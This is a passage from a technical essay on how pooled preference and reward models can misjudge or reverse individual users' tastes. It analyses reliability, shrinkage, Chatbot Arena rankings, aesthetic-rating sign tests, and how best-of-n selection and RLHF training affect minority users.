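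To estimate reliability, the developer can split a user's comparisons randomly into two halves, score the same items from each half, and correlate the scores. Each half has only half the data, so the developer then uses the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to convert the correlation r into an estimate for the full set. A correlation of 0.11 between the halves gives a reliability of about 0.2. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses this method on survey answers and notes that the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. In one comparison, a language model's predictions correlated 0.47 with half of the human respondents, while the two halves correlated only 0.35 with each other. This can happen because the predictions, unlike the other half of the data, contain no sampling noise.

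The reliability estimate has to be for individual users. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, reports split-half reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 for pooled preferences. Those figures show that the average is stable, but the measurements of each person could still be very unreliable.

The formula moves a correlation towards zero without changing its sign. But it describes the average result, and an individual user's result can fall above or below it. A user whose expected correlation has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.22 is therefore much more likely to get a negative result by chance.

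### Fitting all users jointly

Users with few comparisons produce the most extreme results, so they will mostly be the ones with the lowest measured accuracies. Fitting all users together reduces this problem through shrinkage, which pulls each user's estimate towards the population average, especially when the user has given little data.

Suppose many users make 15 comparisons each, and the model's accuracy across users has a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 15.7 points. Sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points. Variances add, so the standard deviation of users' true accuracies is about √(15.7² − 12²), or 10 points. Combining a user's results with this population estimate is equivalent to adding about 22 comparisons at 65% accuracy. For a user with 6 of 15 correct, the combined estimate is 55%, and the chance that the true accuracy is below 50%, meaning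 the model reverses their judgments, is a little over one in four. For a user with 60 of 150 correct, the estimate is 43% and the chance is about 96%.

Shrunken estimates suit decisions about individual users but are poor for counting how many users the model reverses. They are less spread out than the true accuracies, so counting those below 50% usually finds too few reversed users. Counting raw accuracies below 50% finds too many, just as counting noisy weight estimates does. The fitted mean and spread give a better estimate of the total, provided that users don't fall into separate groups.

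A joint fit can also give each user a signed weight on the population model's scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, do this by adding a weight w to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−w(r_A − r_B))

A user with a large positive weight w follows the shared scores closely, a user with a w near zero chooses regardless of them, and a user with a negative w tends to choose against them. The formula would give the same predictions if every score and every weight changed sign, so the data alone can't show which users are reversed. Liu and colleagues settle this by requiring the weights to sum to 1, assuming that most annotators judge responsibly. When they removed the requirement and fitted the model five times, two runs gave one ranking and three gave its exact opposite.

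They call annotators with negative weights "anomalous" and propose warning or excluding them. In a simulation where they flipped or scrambled some annotators' votes, the sign of the weight identified those annotators with about 90% accuracy. But a person with sincerely opposite tastes produces the same votes as someone whose choices have been flipped. A developer who cleaned data this way would remove Karl, and the remaining data would make the population model look better than it is. Developers should repeat comparisons before excluding anyone, since Karl would make the same choice again and a careless annotator often wouldn't.

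Detecting a user whose preferences are reversed on only some features requires a weight for each feature, not just one weight per user. Higashi applied a sign test of this kind to ratings of art and faces.

### Checking each kind of task

Overall accuracy can hide a reversal that affects only one kind of request. If the model correctly predicts 30 of a user's 40 choices about code but only 5 of 20 about personal advice, its overall accuracy is 58%. Random guessing would get 5 or fewer of the 20 advice choices right only 2% of the time, which is good evidence that the model is wrong about this user's preferences on personal advice.

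The kind of task also affects how predictable people are. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave GPT-4 descriptions of individuals and asked it to predict their choices between two responses. It was right 94.6% of the time on a set of Reddit posts, 72.8% on PRISM, 63.5% on opinion surveys and 59.1% on reactions to distressing news articles. They suspect that the Reddit task was easy because one response openly matched the person's description. An accuracy of 60% could be poor for one kind of task and close to the best available for another, so a model's accuracy for one user should be compared with its accuracy for other users on the same task.

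Splitting a user's comparisons by kind of task leaves fewer in each group and creates more chances for a false alarm. A developer who runs six separate tests on a user who chooses at random, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will get at least one false alarm 26% of the time. It is safer to choose a few kinds of task before looking at the results, and to confirm any apparent reversal with new comparisons.

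### A worked case: 115 users of Chatbot Arena

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports how far individuals depart from a shared ranking, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) contains 33,000 of these conversations, involving 20 language models and more than 13,000 users, from April to June 2023.

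Gârbacea and colleagues kept the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, with an average of 59 queries each. They ranked the models for each user from that user's votes alone and correlated each personal ranking with the global one. They left out models the user had never judged. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the exact reverse.

They ranked the models in two ways. One was a Bradley–Terry fit to all of a user's votes at once. The other was Elo, a rating system from chess. Every model starts with the same Elo rating, and the winner of each contest takes points from the loser. The winner takes more points when the win is less expected, up to a maximum of 32 in this study.

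| Correlation with the global ranking | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.432 | 0.043 |
| Standard deviation | 0.257 | 0.283 |
| Lowest | −0.317 | −0.547 |
| Highest | 0.903 | 0.747 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 42.6% | 9.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the global ranking is a poor guide for most users and "actively misleading" for those with clearly negative correlations. They say the columns differ because Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, while Elo smooths each user's ranking towards the aggregate. They therefore think true disagreement may be even greater than the Elo figures suggest.

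Much of the spread in the Bradley–Terry column could be noise. Correlations between random rankings of k models have a standard deviation of 1/√(k − 1), which is 0.23 for 20 models and 0.28 for 13 or 14. The observed standard deviation is 0.283, and users had judged at most 20 models. The lowest correlation, −0.547, isn't remarkable either. A random ranking of 20 models scores that low about 0.6% of the time, so we would expect 0.7 such cases among 115 users. Only 9.6% of users had significant correlations in either direction, and chance alone would produce 5%. Under Elo, the lowest correlation is −0.317, which would not be significant for a single user, let alone for the most extreme of 115.

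Noise also lowers the average correlation. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists ratings for 20 models from nearly the same period, with a standard deviation of about 110 Elo points. A user with 59 votes judges each of 20 models about six times, which leaves an error of at least 140 points on each rating, so that user's ratings have a reliability of at most about 110²/(110² + 142²), or 0.38. By the attenuation formula, a user who agreed completely with the global ranking would show a correlation of only about 0.61. With 25 votes, the correlation would drop to 0.45. By these rough calculations, the observed mean correlation of 0.43 for Elo ratings is not far below what complete agreement would produce.

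The gap between the two methods is harder to explain, but it can't come from a difference in taste, because both methods used the same votes. They also share an underlying formula. Liu and colleagues show that each Elo update is a small step towards the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the two methods gave almost the same ranking on the full Arena data. Elo also can't have smoothed a user's ranking towards the global one, because every model started with the same score and only that user's votes changed the scores. Equal starting scores pull the models towards a tie, so the positive correlation of 0.43 must come from the votes.

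Sparse votes probably account for part of the gap. As Glickman illustrates, if one model beats another five times out of five, the best-fitting difference between their scores is infinite. A user with 25 votes sees most models two or three times, so even random voting would leave about 7 of 20 models with only wins or only losses. Without shrinkage, Bradley–Terry can't order the undefeated models reliably. Elo avoids infinite scores because a few votes can change a rating only by a limited amount. Still, a model that won every contest should rank near the top under either method, so it isn't clear that sparse votes alone could reduce the mean from 0.43 to 0.04. The calculation may also have treated ties or extreme scores in a way that scrambled the order.

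A simulation could settle whether the published correlations are evidence of different tastes. The researcher would simulate 115 users who all share the global ranking, give them the same contests as the real users, generate noisy votes and compute both correlations. If the results resembled the published ones, the published correlations would be no evidence that tastes differ. Higashi ran a similar check in reverse, simulating raters as noisy as the real ones to see whether the analysis could detect a real difference.

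Heavier voters in the same dataset also seem to agree substantially. Liu and colleagues analysed 42 annotators with at least 50 votes each. A single shared ranking predicted their votes with an AUC of 0.75, meaning it gave a higher win probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss 75% of the time. Adding a personal weight for each annotator raised the AUC only to 0.76, though one weight can't capture every difference in taste. A ranking unrelated to most people's preferences would have scored close to 0.5.

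Gârbacea and colleagues offer evidence that the personal rankings contain real information. They predicted users' ratings of the models from the topics and style of their queries, and reduced the average error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry compared with predicting the average user's ratings for everyone. But the test covered only 18 users, and they chose the design of their prediction models by how well it performed on those same users, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. The users had also asked different questions. If one model is better at code and another at fiction, a programmer and a novelist will rank them differently even if they agree about every individual answer.

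Users probably differ in which models suit them, but these data can't show that the global ranking is backwards for any particular user. Testing that would require shared prompts, repeated comparisons and many more votes per person.

### Telling the cases apart

| User | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Repeated comparisons | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Whole interval below 50% | Usually the same choice | Confirm on new prompts |
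| Indifferent to what the model scores | Close to 50%, with a narrow interval | Same choice if other features matter to the user, about 50% if none do | Look for missing features |
| Inconsistent | Close to 50% | Choices often change, even after "much better", or follow the position on screen | Check attention before excluding the user |
| Badly measured | Anywhere, with a wide interval | Too few to judge | Collect more comparisons and rely on the shrunken estimate until then |

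## How many users are reversed, and in which judgments

Between none and about 10% of people judge against the consensus overall in the most direct counts so far, which come from ratings of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. The share depends on what people are judging and who the raters are. Studies of chatbot answers show that general models often mispredict what an individual wants, but they don't show how many users' judgments a population model reverses.

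### Grey sheep and black sheep

Designers of recommender systems encountered atypical users long before anyone fitted preference models to chatbot answers. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, described a system that used readers' opinions to help other people find articles in online newsgroups, a method called collaborative filtering. The method works best for users whose tastes resemble those of other users, and researchers came to call the rest grey sheep or black sheep, though definitions vary. *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022) defines grey sheep as people who don't consistently agree or disagree with any group, while *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) applies the term to anyone unlike most other users. *From Data to Decisions* (2024) places grey sheep between "white sheep", who share the majority's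 taste, and black sheep, whose taste is highly unusual. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Ranking-based Recommendation* (2015) defines black sheep as people whose opinions correlate with those of few others or none. The usual remedy is to rely less on other people's ratings. *A Survey of Recommender System Techniques and the Ecommerce Domain* (2022) recommends also using the content of the items, and the programme of a 1999 *Workshop on Recommender Systems* lists a paper on doing this for an online newspaper. *A session-based song recommendation approach involving user characterization* (2020) describes earlier work that clustered users to find the grey sheep and then served them from their own profiles.

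These labels don't fit Karl well, because a filter could predict his choices by reversing the majority's. Depending on the definition, a count of grey sheep would either exclude him or count him together with people like Ines.

### Four models and a sign test

Higashi separated these cases using ten public datasets, in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. In his models, each item has eight numbers that serve as its features. Each person has four numbers, which a program estimates from some of that person's own judgments, sometimes as few as 10 to 20. Four models make different assumptions about how people can differ:

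- No differences: everyone has the consensus weights.
- Same-sign reweighting: each person multiplies each consensus weight by a positive number of their own.
- Reversal allowed: a person's weights can have any sign.
- Item-specific tastes: a person can also have a separate adjustment for each item.

Higashi tested the models on people whose judgments he left out of training. For each person, the program estimated the four numbers from some of their judgments and predicted the rest. If allowing reversal improves these predictions, same-sign reweighting doesn't fully describe how people differ.

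A lack of improvement doesn't prove that nobody is reversed, because a model can reverse a preference using only positive multipliers. Suppose it learns two copies of bluntness, with consensus weights of +1 and −2, which sum to −1. If Karl's multipliers are 3 and 0.5, his total weight is 3 − 1 = +2, the opposite sign from the consensus, even though both multipliers are positive.

Higashi therefore also ran a sign test, which fits weights to each person's ratings separately and compares them with the pooled weights. If the angle between the two sets of weights exceeds 90°, the person is opposed overall and is a reversed user under the angle formula. The test also finds the main axis, the direction along which people's weights vary most, and counts the people on the opposite side of it from the consensus. Those who still agree with the consensus overall are partly reversed.

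The table gives results for the five datasets with a sign test. The consensus column shows how well other people's ratings predict an individual's, as a correlation. The two gain columns show how much personal weights add to the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

| Judgments (dataset) | People | Consensus | Gain from reweighting | Further gain from allowing reversal | Opposite side of main axis | Opposed overall |
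|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (London Set) | 2,501 | 0.59 | +0.033 | +0.001 | – | 1.6% |
| Faces (SCUT-FBP5500) | 60 | 0.78 | +0.001 | +0.006 | – | 0% |
| Artworks (LAPIS) | 553 | 0.44 | +0.123 | +0.021 | 28% | 9.6% |
| Photographs (EVA) | 175 | 0.43 | +0.017 | +0.020 | 29% | 0% |
| Jokes (Jester) | 11,067 | 0.34 | +0.056 | +0.004 | – | 10%, attributed to noise |

### Faces: the same direction, different emphasis

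In the London Set, 2,501 people rated the attractiveness of 102 faces, and only about 40 of them opposed the consensus overall. Even those 40 may be the product of noise. When Higashi required the fitted weights to have the same sign as the consensus, the average correlation rose by 0.045, because the reversed weights had mostly fitted noise.

In SCUT-FBP5500, each of the 60 raters judged 5,500 faces, so their individual weights are unusually reliable. None of the raters was opposed, and although the true share of opponents could still be as high as about 5% with a sample of 60, this shows that the London Set result isn't just a failure to detect opponents from too few ratings.

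Two face datasets showed a small gain from allowing reversal, which Higashi says he can't yet interpret. In SCUT-FBP5500, the gain appeared only after 500 ratings per person. In the other, participants arranged faces on a screen by how similar their personalities seemed, a task that doesn't involve judging which face is better. Accounting for item-specific tastes never improved predictions for faces the model hadn't seen.

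### Artworks: a tail that crosses zero

LAPIS contains ratings of 11,723 artworks, with a median of 479 ratings per person. Its main axis runs from abstract to figurative art and accounts for 64% of the variation in people's weights. The consensus favours figurative works, but 28% of raters were on the abstract side. Higashi split the artworks into halves and measured each rater's preference for abstract art in both. The two measurements correlated at 0.96, so their preferences were consistent.

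Only 9.6% were opposed overall, because the consensus also depends on other features, and most lovers of abstract art agree with everyone else on those. A rough calculation shows that a single continuous spread of weights is enough to explain both percentages. Higashi reports a cosine of 0.59 between the main axis and the consensus direction. If the standard deviation of people's weights on the main axis is 1, the consensus has a weight of 0.62 on that axis and about 0.85 on everything else combined. Someone who shares the consensus on everything else is opposed overall only if their main-axis weight is below −0.85²/0.62, or about −1.16. On a bell curve centred on 0.62, about 4% of people fall below that. People also vary on the other features, and if all of that variation lay along the rest of the consensus direction, the share would be about 11%. The measured 9.6% lies between 4% and 11%.

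Higashi's own checks also favour a continuous spread of raters over two separate groups. The distribution of people along the main axis had one peak. When he simulated raters with a continuous spread, allowing reversal improved predictions most for those with the most opposed weights, as it had for the real raters. When he instead reversed a separate 10% of simulated raters, the improvement was small and didn't follow that pattern, though the sign test still identified the reversed raters.

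Even for pairs of artworks with nearly the same average rating, allowing reversal adds little on average. The consensus model predicted a person's choice 51% of the time, reweighting 62%, and the model with reversal 63%. But the gain from allowing reversal was larger for raters who differed more from the consensus. It was 0.009 in the quarter of raters whose weights most often had the same sign as the consensus weights, and 0.035 in the quarter whose weights did so least often.

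### Photographs: opposed on one axis, never overall

In EVA, 29% of raters were on the opposite side of the main axis from most people, almost the same share as for artworks. They preferred still lifes and close-ups to the landscapes and architecture that most people liked. But none of the 175 raters opposed the consensus overall, because the main axis accounted for only 40% of the variation between people, and those who opposed the consensus on it agreed with enough of it in other respects.

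If photographs differed equally in every direction, the population model would predict every EVA rater's judgments of them better than chance. For artworks, it would do no better than chance for about one LAPIS rater in ten. A developer who looked only at the main axis would miss this difference.

On a second photograph dataset, AADB, allowing reversal improved predictions by only 0.003, which could be chance. Higashi reduced EVA to the same number of raters as AADB and still found a gain, so the number of raters doesn't explain why the results differ. The datasets also differ in rating scale, choice of photographs and how many people rated each photograph, and any of these could be responsible.

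### Weak agreement is not reversal

Other people's ratings predict an individual's about equally well for artworks and for the photographs in EVA, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.43. But 9.6% of the artwork raters opposed the consensus overall, and none of the photograph raters did. The average doesn't show whether a correlation is low because people care about different things, because their ratings are noisy, or because some of them oppose the consensus.

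Jokes had the weakest consensus, at 0.34, but allowing reversal added only 0.004. The sign test put 10% of raters on the opposite side overall, which Higashi attributes to noise. The median rater had judged only 70 jokes, and weights estimated from two halves of a person's ratings correlated at just 0.26. After correcting for noise, he found no evidence of opposed weights on average.

The question remains open for jokes. In the quarter of raters whose weights appeared most opposed, forbidding reversal reduced the predicted correlation by 0.065, which suggests that some people find funny what others don't. The models also missed much of people's taste in jokes, since a standard collaborative filter gained 0.10 from 50 ratings per person, while reweighting gained 0.056. They can't detect a reversal in a feature they don't include.

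Smell ratings are a clearer case of disagreement that a personal model can't use. In another dataset, 55 people rated how pleasant different molecules smelled. Differences between molecules and between people's average ratings left 68% of the variation unexplained. But when the same people smelled a molecule again, the unexplained parts of their two ratings correlated at only 0.31. A personal model did no better than the consensus.

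### The same artworks, different raters

The share of opposed raters can vary between art datasets. In the XPASS-Vis dataset, 129 people, mostly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the LAPIS artworks. Four of them (3.1%) were opposed overall. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 8%, but the difference from 9.6% is larger than chance would usually produce.

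Personal weights also improved predictions less for the students (0.028) than for the LAPIS raters (0.123). To check whether the smaller dataset was responsible, Higashi cut LAPIS down to 129 raters with 227 ratings each, and the gain was still 0.093. When he swapped the models, the one trained on LAPIS raters gained only 0.043 in predicting the students, while the one trained on students gained 0.085 in predicting LAPIS raters. The difference therefore lies in the raters' answers, but we can't tell from two samples whether it comes from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale.

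A percentage measured in one group of users may not hold in another, because the consensus depends on which raters the developer pools. A person who prefers abstract art disagrees with most LAPIS raters but would probably agree with the consensus in a group of abstract painters.

A questionnaire may not help much in finding the opposed users either. For LAPIS raters, the four numbers estimated from a person's ratings predicted their preference for abstract art very well but contained almost no information about the person's age, sex or declared interest in art.

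### From one domain to another

The students also rated fashion and landscapes, so Higashi could test whether people who oppose the consensus on art also tend to oppose it elsewhere. None of his measures of opposition in one domain predicted the same measure in another, with correlations of at most 0.17 in either direction. How close a person's weights were to the consensus did carry over slightly, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.29 between domains.

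This is limited evidence about reversed users, because four of the students were opposed overall on art, none on fashion and one on landscapes, which left almost nobody to follow from one domain to another. The correlations mostly reflect differences in how much people agree with the consensus. With 129 people, a true correlation of 0.2 would also go undetected more than a third of the time, and noise in the measures makes detection harder. The result is a good reason to test each domain separately, as recommended earlier, but it can't rule out a small group of people who oppose the consensus across domains.

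### Limits of the study

Higashi reanalysed existing data and didn't register his hypotheses in advance. He devised the four models after analysing the first dataset and settled on his interpretation of the artwork results after seeing them. The simulations and the second group of raters test that interpretation, but he chose those tests knowing what he had found.

The comparison between kinds of judgment also rests on few datasets. Apart from faces, Higashi had one set of artworks rated by two groups, two photograph datasets with conflicting results, and one set of jokes. No dataset had the same people rate both faces and artworks, so the difference between the two could be due to the raters.

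Heavy raters are overrepresented in some of the samples. To estimate individual weights, Higashi kept only the 175 of EVA's 1,094 raters who had judged at least 100 photographs and the 11,067 of Jester's 54,905 who had judged at least 50 jokes. People who rate that many items may have different tastes from those who stop early.

For a chatbot developer, the study's main limitation is that it covers paintings. How abstract a painting is doesn't depend on why someone is looking at it, but the length or bluntness a chatbot user wants may change with their question. The study shows how to measure reversal and that the result can vary from 0% to about 10%, but it doesn't indicate what the figure would be for chatbot answers.

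### Chatbot answers that fit one user's needs

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well general preference models recognise what an individual wants. They started from 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a short list of things that user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. The researchers gave each preference model the question and both answers, but not the list or the user's history, and tested whether it picked the answer that followed the list.

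The best general model, again Gemini-3-Flash, was right 72% of the time on arts and entertainment and 76% on both lifestyle and society. When it was given the user's list, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. The pairs are therefore easy for a judge who knows what the user wants, and that knowledge raised the model's accuracy by more than 20 points.

The two answers in each pair were supposed to differ only in how well they fitted the user, but human raters also found the rejected answers less helpful, by 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 5. A classifier given only how often an answer used common words such as "the" and "of" could tell preferred answers from rejected ones 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that the preference models weren't relying on such clues, because rewording the answers barely changed the models' accuracy. They attribute the above-chance results mainly to overlap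 between what one user wants and what most people want. In their example, a user with a problem at work wants advice on talking to a supervisor, which most readers would also consider sensible.

Each user supplied only one question, so an accuracy of 76% doesn't imply that the model reverses the judgments of 24% of users. As in the 80/20 example, one comparison per user isn't enough to distinguish a divided population from a uniform one.

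The pairs Ma and colleagues built also make reversals hard to show, because the rejected answer leaves out what the user asked for but doesn't offer what a typical user would prefer instead. A model that picks it may only lack information about the user's needs, just as the population model lacks the information that Ines likes jokes. To show a reversal, the test would have to compare an answer that suits the user with one that suits the majority, and repeat this many times for the same person.

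### Judges who know the criterion

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies judging when the judge has information about what the user wants. It uses 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, limited to creative and everyday requests where technical accuracy mattered little. Two annotators re-read 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

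The researchers then had GPT-4o read each pair of answers and write separate criteria that would favour each one. The criteria favouring the winning answers didn't form a distinct group from those favouring the losing ones. Detailed answers won some comparisons and concise ones won others.

Each pair provided two tests of a language model acting as a judge. The judge received a criterion that agreed with the original user's choice in one test and a criterion that favoured the rejected answer in the other. A judge that applied the criteria perfectly would do equally well on both.

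| Judge | Criterion agrees with the original choice | Criterion runs against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% |
| Customisable model, 4 billion parameters | 97.0% | 97.5% |

GPT-4.1 made about two and a half times as many errors when the criterion contradicted the original choice, and Gemini-2.5-Pro made more than three times as many. Jia and colleagues conclude that the judges had learned the crowd's preferences in training and kept reverting to them, even when told to apply a different criterion. If this is right, Karl would get a less reliable judge than Marta even after telling the system that he likes blunt answers.

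Another explanation is that criteria favouring the rejected answer were harder to apply. If that answer was simply worse, GPT-4o may have struggled to write criteria that favoured it. The model in the bottom row of the table, which Jia and colleagues trained to follow stated criteria, did equally well in both directions. The criteria therefore contained enough information to identify the right answer, so difficulty applying them is unlikely to be the full explanation. However, the model may have learned GPT-4o's phrasing, since GPT-4o wrote the criteria for both training and testing. Criteria that users write could be vaguer, and people don't always follow the criteria they state.

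The study can't show how many users are reversed, because half of its criteria opposed the original choice by design. Every pair of answers produced one criterion in favour of each. The researchers also didn't group the comparisons by user. A criterion that opposes one person's choice may agree with most people's, and the same person may reject a long answer in one comparison and choose one in another.

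On requests without criteria, the best of seven specialised preference models agreed with users' choices 68% to 69% of the time. Jia and colleagues infer that preferences on such requests split roughly 70 to 30. But noise in people's choices could also limit accuracy to about 70%, so the figure is compatible with many reversed users or with none.

### What a count would require

To count a chatbot's reversed users, a researcher would have to run the earlier single-user test on a sample of the chatbot's users. The Chatbot Arena correlations are too noisy to classify individuals, and a test of personal models on PRISM and Community Alignment produced a null result.

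A study of 200 users could distinguish a population like the LAPIS raters from one like the London Set, provided it classified each person correctly. If 20 of the 200 were reversed, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 15%. If 4 were, it would run from about 1% to 5%. Even with 150 comparisons per user, the study would miss some mildly reversed users, so the researcher should estimate the total number of reversed users from a joint fit. The study would take 30,000 comparisons, about an eighth of the number in Community Alignment.

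## What a reversed model does to minority users once a system is optimised

A preference model that is wrong about a user harms that user only when someone acts on its scores. When a developer selects or trains for high scores, users who share the consensus get better answers, but users whose judgments the model reverses get answers they like less than the ones the system would have written without this optimisation. Stronger optimisation widens the gap between the two groups.

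### The best of n answers

In best-of-n, the size of the effect follows from one correlation. Put the model's scores and the user's own values for the same answers on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that together they follow a bell curve with correlation ρ. The user's value then splits into two parts:

user's value = ρ × model's score + a remainder unrelated to the score

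Picking the top-scoring answer raises the first part and leaves the remainder at zero on average, so

average value to the user = ρ × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

With 16 candidates, the expected maximum score is 1.77 standard deviations above average. A user with ρ = 0.5 gets an answer 0.88 standard deviations better than average, at about the 81st percentile. A user with ρ = −0.3 gets one 0.53 standard deviations worse than average, at about the 30th percentile, and would do better with the first answer the system wrote.

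The table also gives the average for a population where 80% of users have a correlation of 0.5 and 20% have a correlation of −0.3.

| Candidates | Expected top score | User at ρ = 0.5 | User at ρ = −0.3 | Average of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.51 | −0.31 | +0.35 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +0.88 | −0.53 | +0.60 |
| 40 | 2.16 | +1.08 | −0.65 | +0.73 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.85 |

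A developer who tracked only the last column would see every increase in n as an improvement.

The angle formula gives a pairwise accuracy of about 40% for a user whose correlation with the model's scores is −0.3. That is not far below chance, but with 16 candidates this user would prefer a randomly drawn answer to the selected one about 65% of the time. Ines, whose taste is unrelated to the scores, in effect gets a random answer however many candidates there are. Karl's weights are the exact opposite of the model's, so best-of-16 always shows him the answer he likes least.

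The relevant correlation is the one among answers to the same prompt, because the system chooses among those answers. A user and a model may agree that some prompts produce better answers than others and still disagree about which answer to a given prompt is best. The calculation also assumes that the correlation holds for extreme scores. But the top-scoring answer out of 100 may be one that the model has misjudged, and then users who share the consensus gain less than the table indicates.

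### Training a policy on the scores

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect and isn't limited to a fixed number of candidates. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the starting language model, the best possible policy has a known form, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use in their proofs:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

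In the 80/20 example, the concise answer scored 1.05 higher than the long one. Suppose the starting model writes each half the time. With β = 1, the trained policy writes the concise answer 74% of the time, the same as its share of the pooled choices. This rises to 89% with β = 0.5 and above 99.99% with β = 0.1. The minority's votes narrowed the score gap, but when the penalty is weak (small β), they have almost no effect on what the policy writes.

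If scores and values follow bell curves, training raises the average score by 1/β standard deviations and changes the user's average value by ρ/β standard deviations. At β = 0.5, a user with ρ = −0.3 loses 0.6 standard deviations, and halving β doubles the loss. In best-of-n, going from 16 to 100 candidates increases that user's loss by only about 40%.

### A theorem about one policy for several groups

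Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a single pooled model must fall short for some group whenever groups want different things. To their knowledge, this was the first such result for RLHF.

- The diversity between two groups is the total variation distance between their preferences. For a choice between two answers, this is the difference between the groups' probabilities of picking the first one.
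- ε measures how unusual group u is. It is u's distance from some reference group, minus the distance of the next-furthest group from that same reference group.
- The alignment gap is the penalised score, by u's own standards, of the best policy for u, minus that of the policy trained on the pooled model.

With η for group u's share of the feedback, the theorem states

alignment gap ≥ λ × ε × (1 − η) / (64 × β² × L × D²)

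D is the maximum size of an answer's features, and L is a constant that depends on how small the policy's probabilities can get. λ measures how well the answers distinguish the features from one another. If two features always occur together, λ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Otherwise, the guaranteed gap grows as the group becomes more unusual, as its share of the feedback shrinks, and as the penalty weakens.

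The proof has four steps. First, pooled fitting recovers the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares. Second, that average is at least ε × (1 − η) away from group u's preferences. Third, Bradley–Terry probabilities change only gradually with the weights, so a distance between probabilities implies a distance between the weights of the pooled model and those of a model fitted to u alone. Fourth, by the formula for the trained policy, different weights give different policies, and any policy other than u's own best one has a lower penalised score for u.

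In the 80/20 example, the distance in Li and colleagues' lemma is ε × (1 − η), or 0.64 for the minority.

The published bound needs two corrections. The last step of the proof squares the distance between the weights, so the theorem should contain the square of ε × (1 − η), not ε × (1 − η) itself. For the minority in the example, this changes the value from 0.64 to 0.41. The proof also gives the penalty a weight of 1 at a point where the weight should be β, and correcting this changes the theorem's 1/β² to 1/β. Neither correction removes the gap, but both can make the guaranteed gap smaller.

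The theorem assumes unlimited data, scores that are linear in the features, a finite number of groups with fixed preferences, and one group that is further from the rest than any other group is. If two groups tie for furthest, ε is zero.

The theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result proves a shortfall from the ideal, which isn't necessarily harm. With bell-curve scores and β = 1, the gap is exactly 1 − ρ, so a user with ρ = 0.5 has a gap of 0.5 but still ends up 0.5 standard deviations better off than before training, while a user with ρ = −0.3 has a gap of 1.3 and ends up 0.3 standard deviations worse off. The theorem covers both users without distinguishing between them, so a developer can't use it to determine whether training has left anyone worse off.

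### What the experiments measured

The experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues bear on that question, though with simulated users. In the first, the small language model GPT-2 continued film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. The policy trained on the pooled model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. But the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care whether a review was positive, so a short, positive review would have pleased everyone. In this respect, the minority users resemble Ines more than Karl.

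The second experiment used groups with opposed instructions. GPT-4 played the users. One group wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and tested the pooled preference model on each group. The last column weights the two accuracies by group size. (The published total is their simple average, which falls from 69% to 57%.)

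| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

The model is about as accurate overall at 10:1 as at 1:1, but at 10:1 it is wrong about the minority's choices more often than right. The published accuracies are all multiples of 0.4 points, which would fit 250 test comparisons per group. If so, the 95% interval for the 42% is 36% to 48%, entirely below the 50% expected by chance, while the 45% could be due to chance. The groups' preferences can't have been exact opposites, because the model's accuracies on the two groups would then add up to 100%. At 1:1, one model predicted both groups' choices fairly well, presumably because both preferred answers that were good in other ways.

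Chakraborty and colleagues then used these pooled models to train policies from the language model Tulu2-7B. They did the same for two more pairs of groups, one divided over concise or very informative answers and the other over friendly or unfriendly ones. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with the untrained model's, following each group's instructions. At 10:1, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy 54% to 56% of the time when judging for the majority groups, but only 45% to 46% of the time when judging for the minority groups. By this measure, training left the minority groups slightly worse off than they were with the untrained model.

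With only 50 test prompts, a single win rate of 45% could be due to chance. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because the minority's win rate was below 50% in eight of the nine combinations of group pair and uneven ratio. But those nine results aren't independent, because they share the same prompts and the same untrained model.

### When the scores are right for each user

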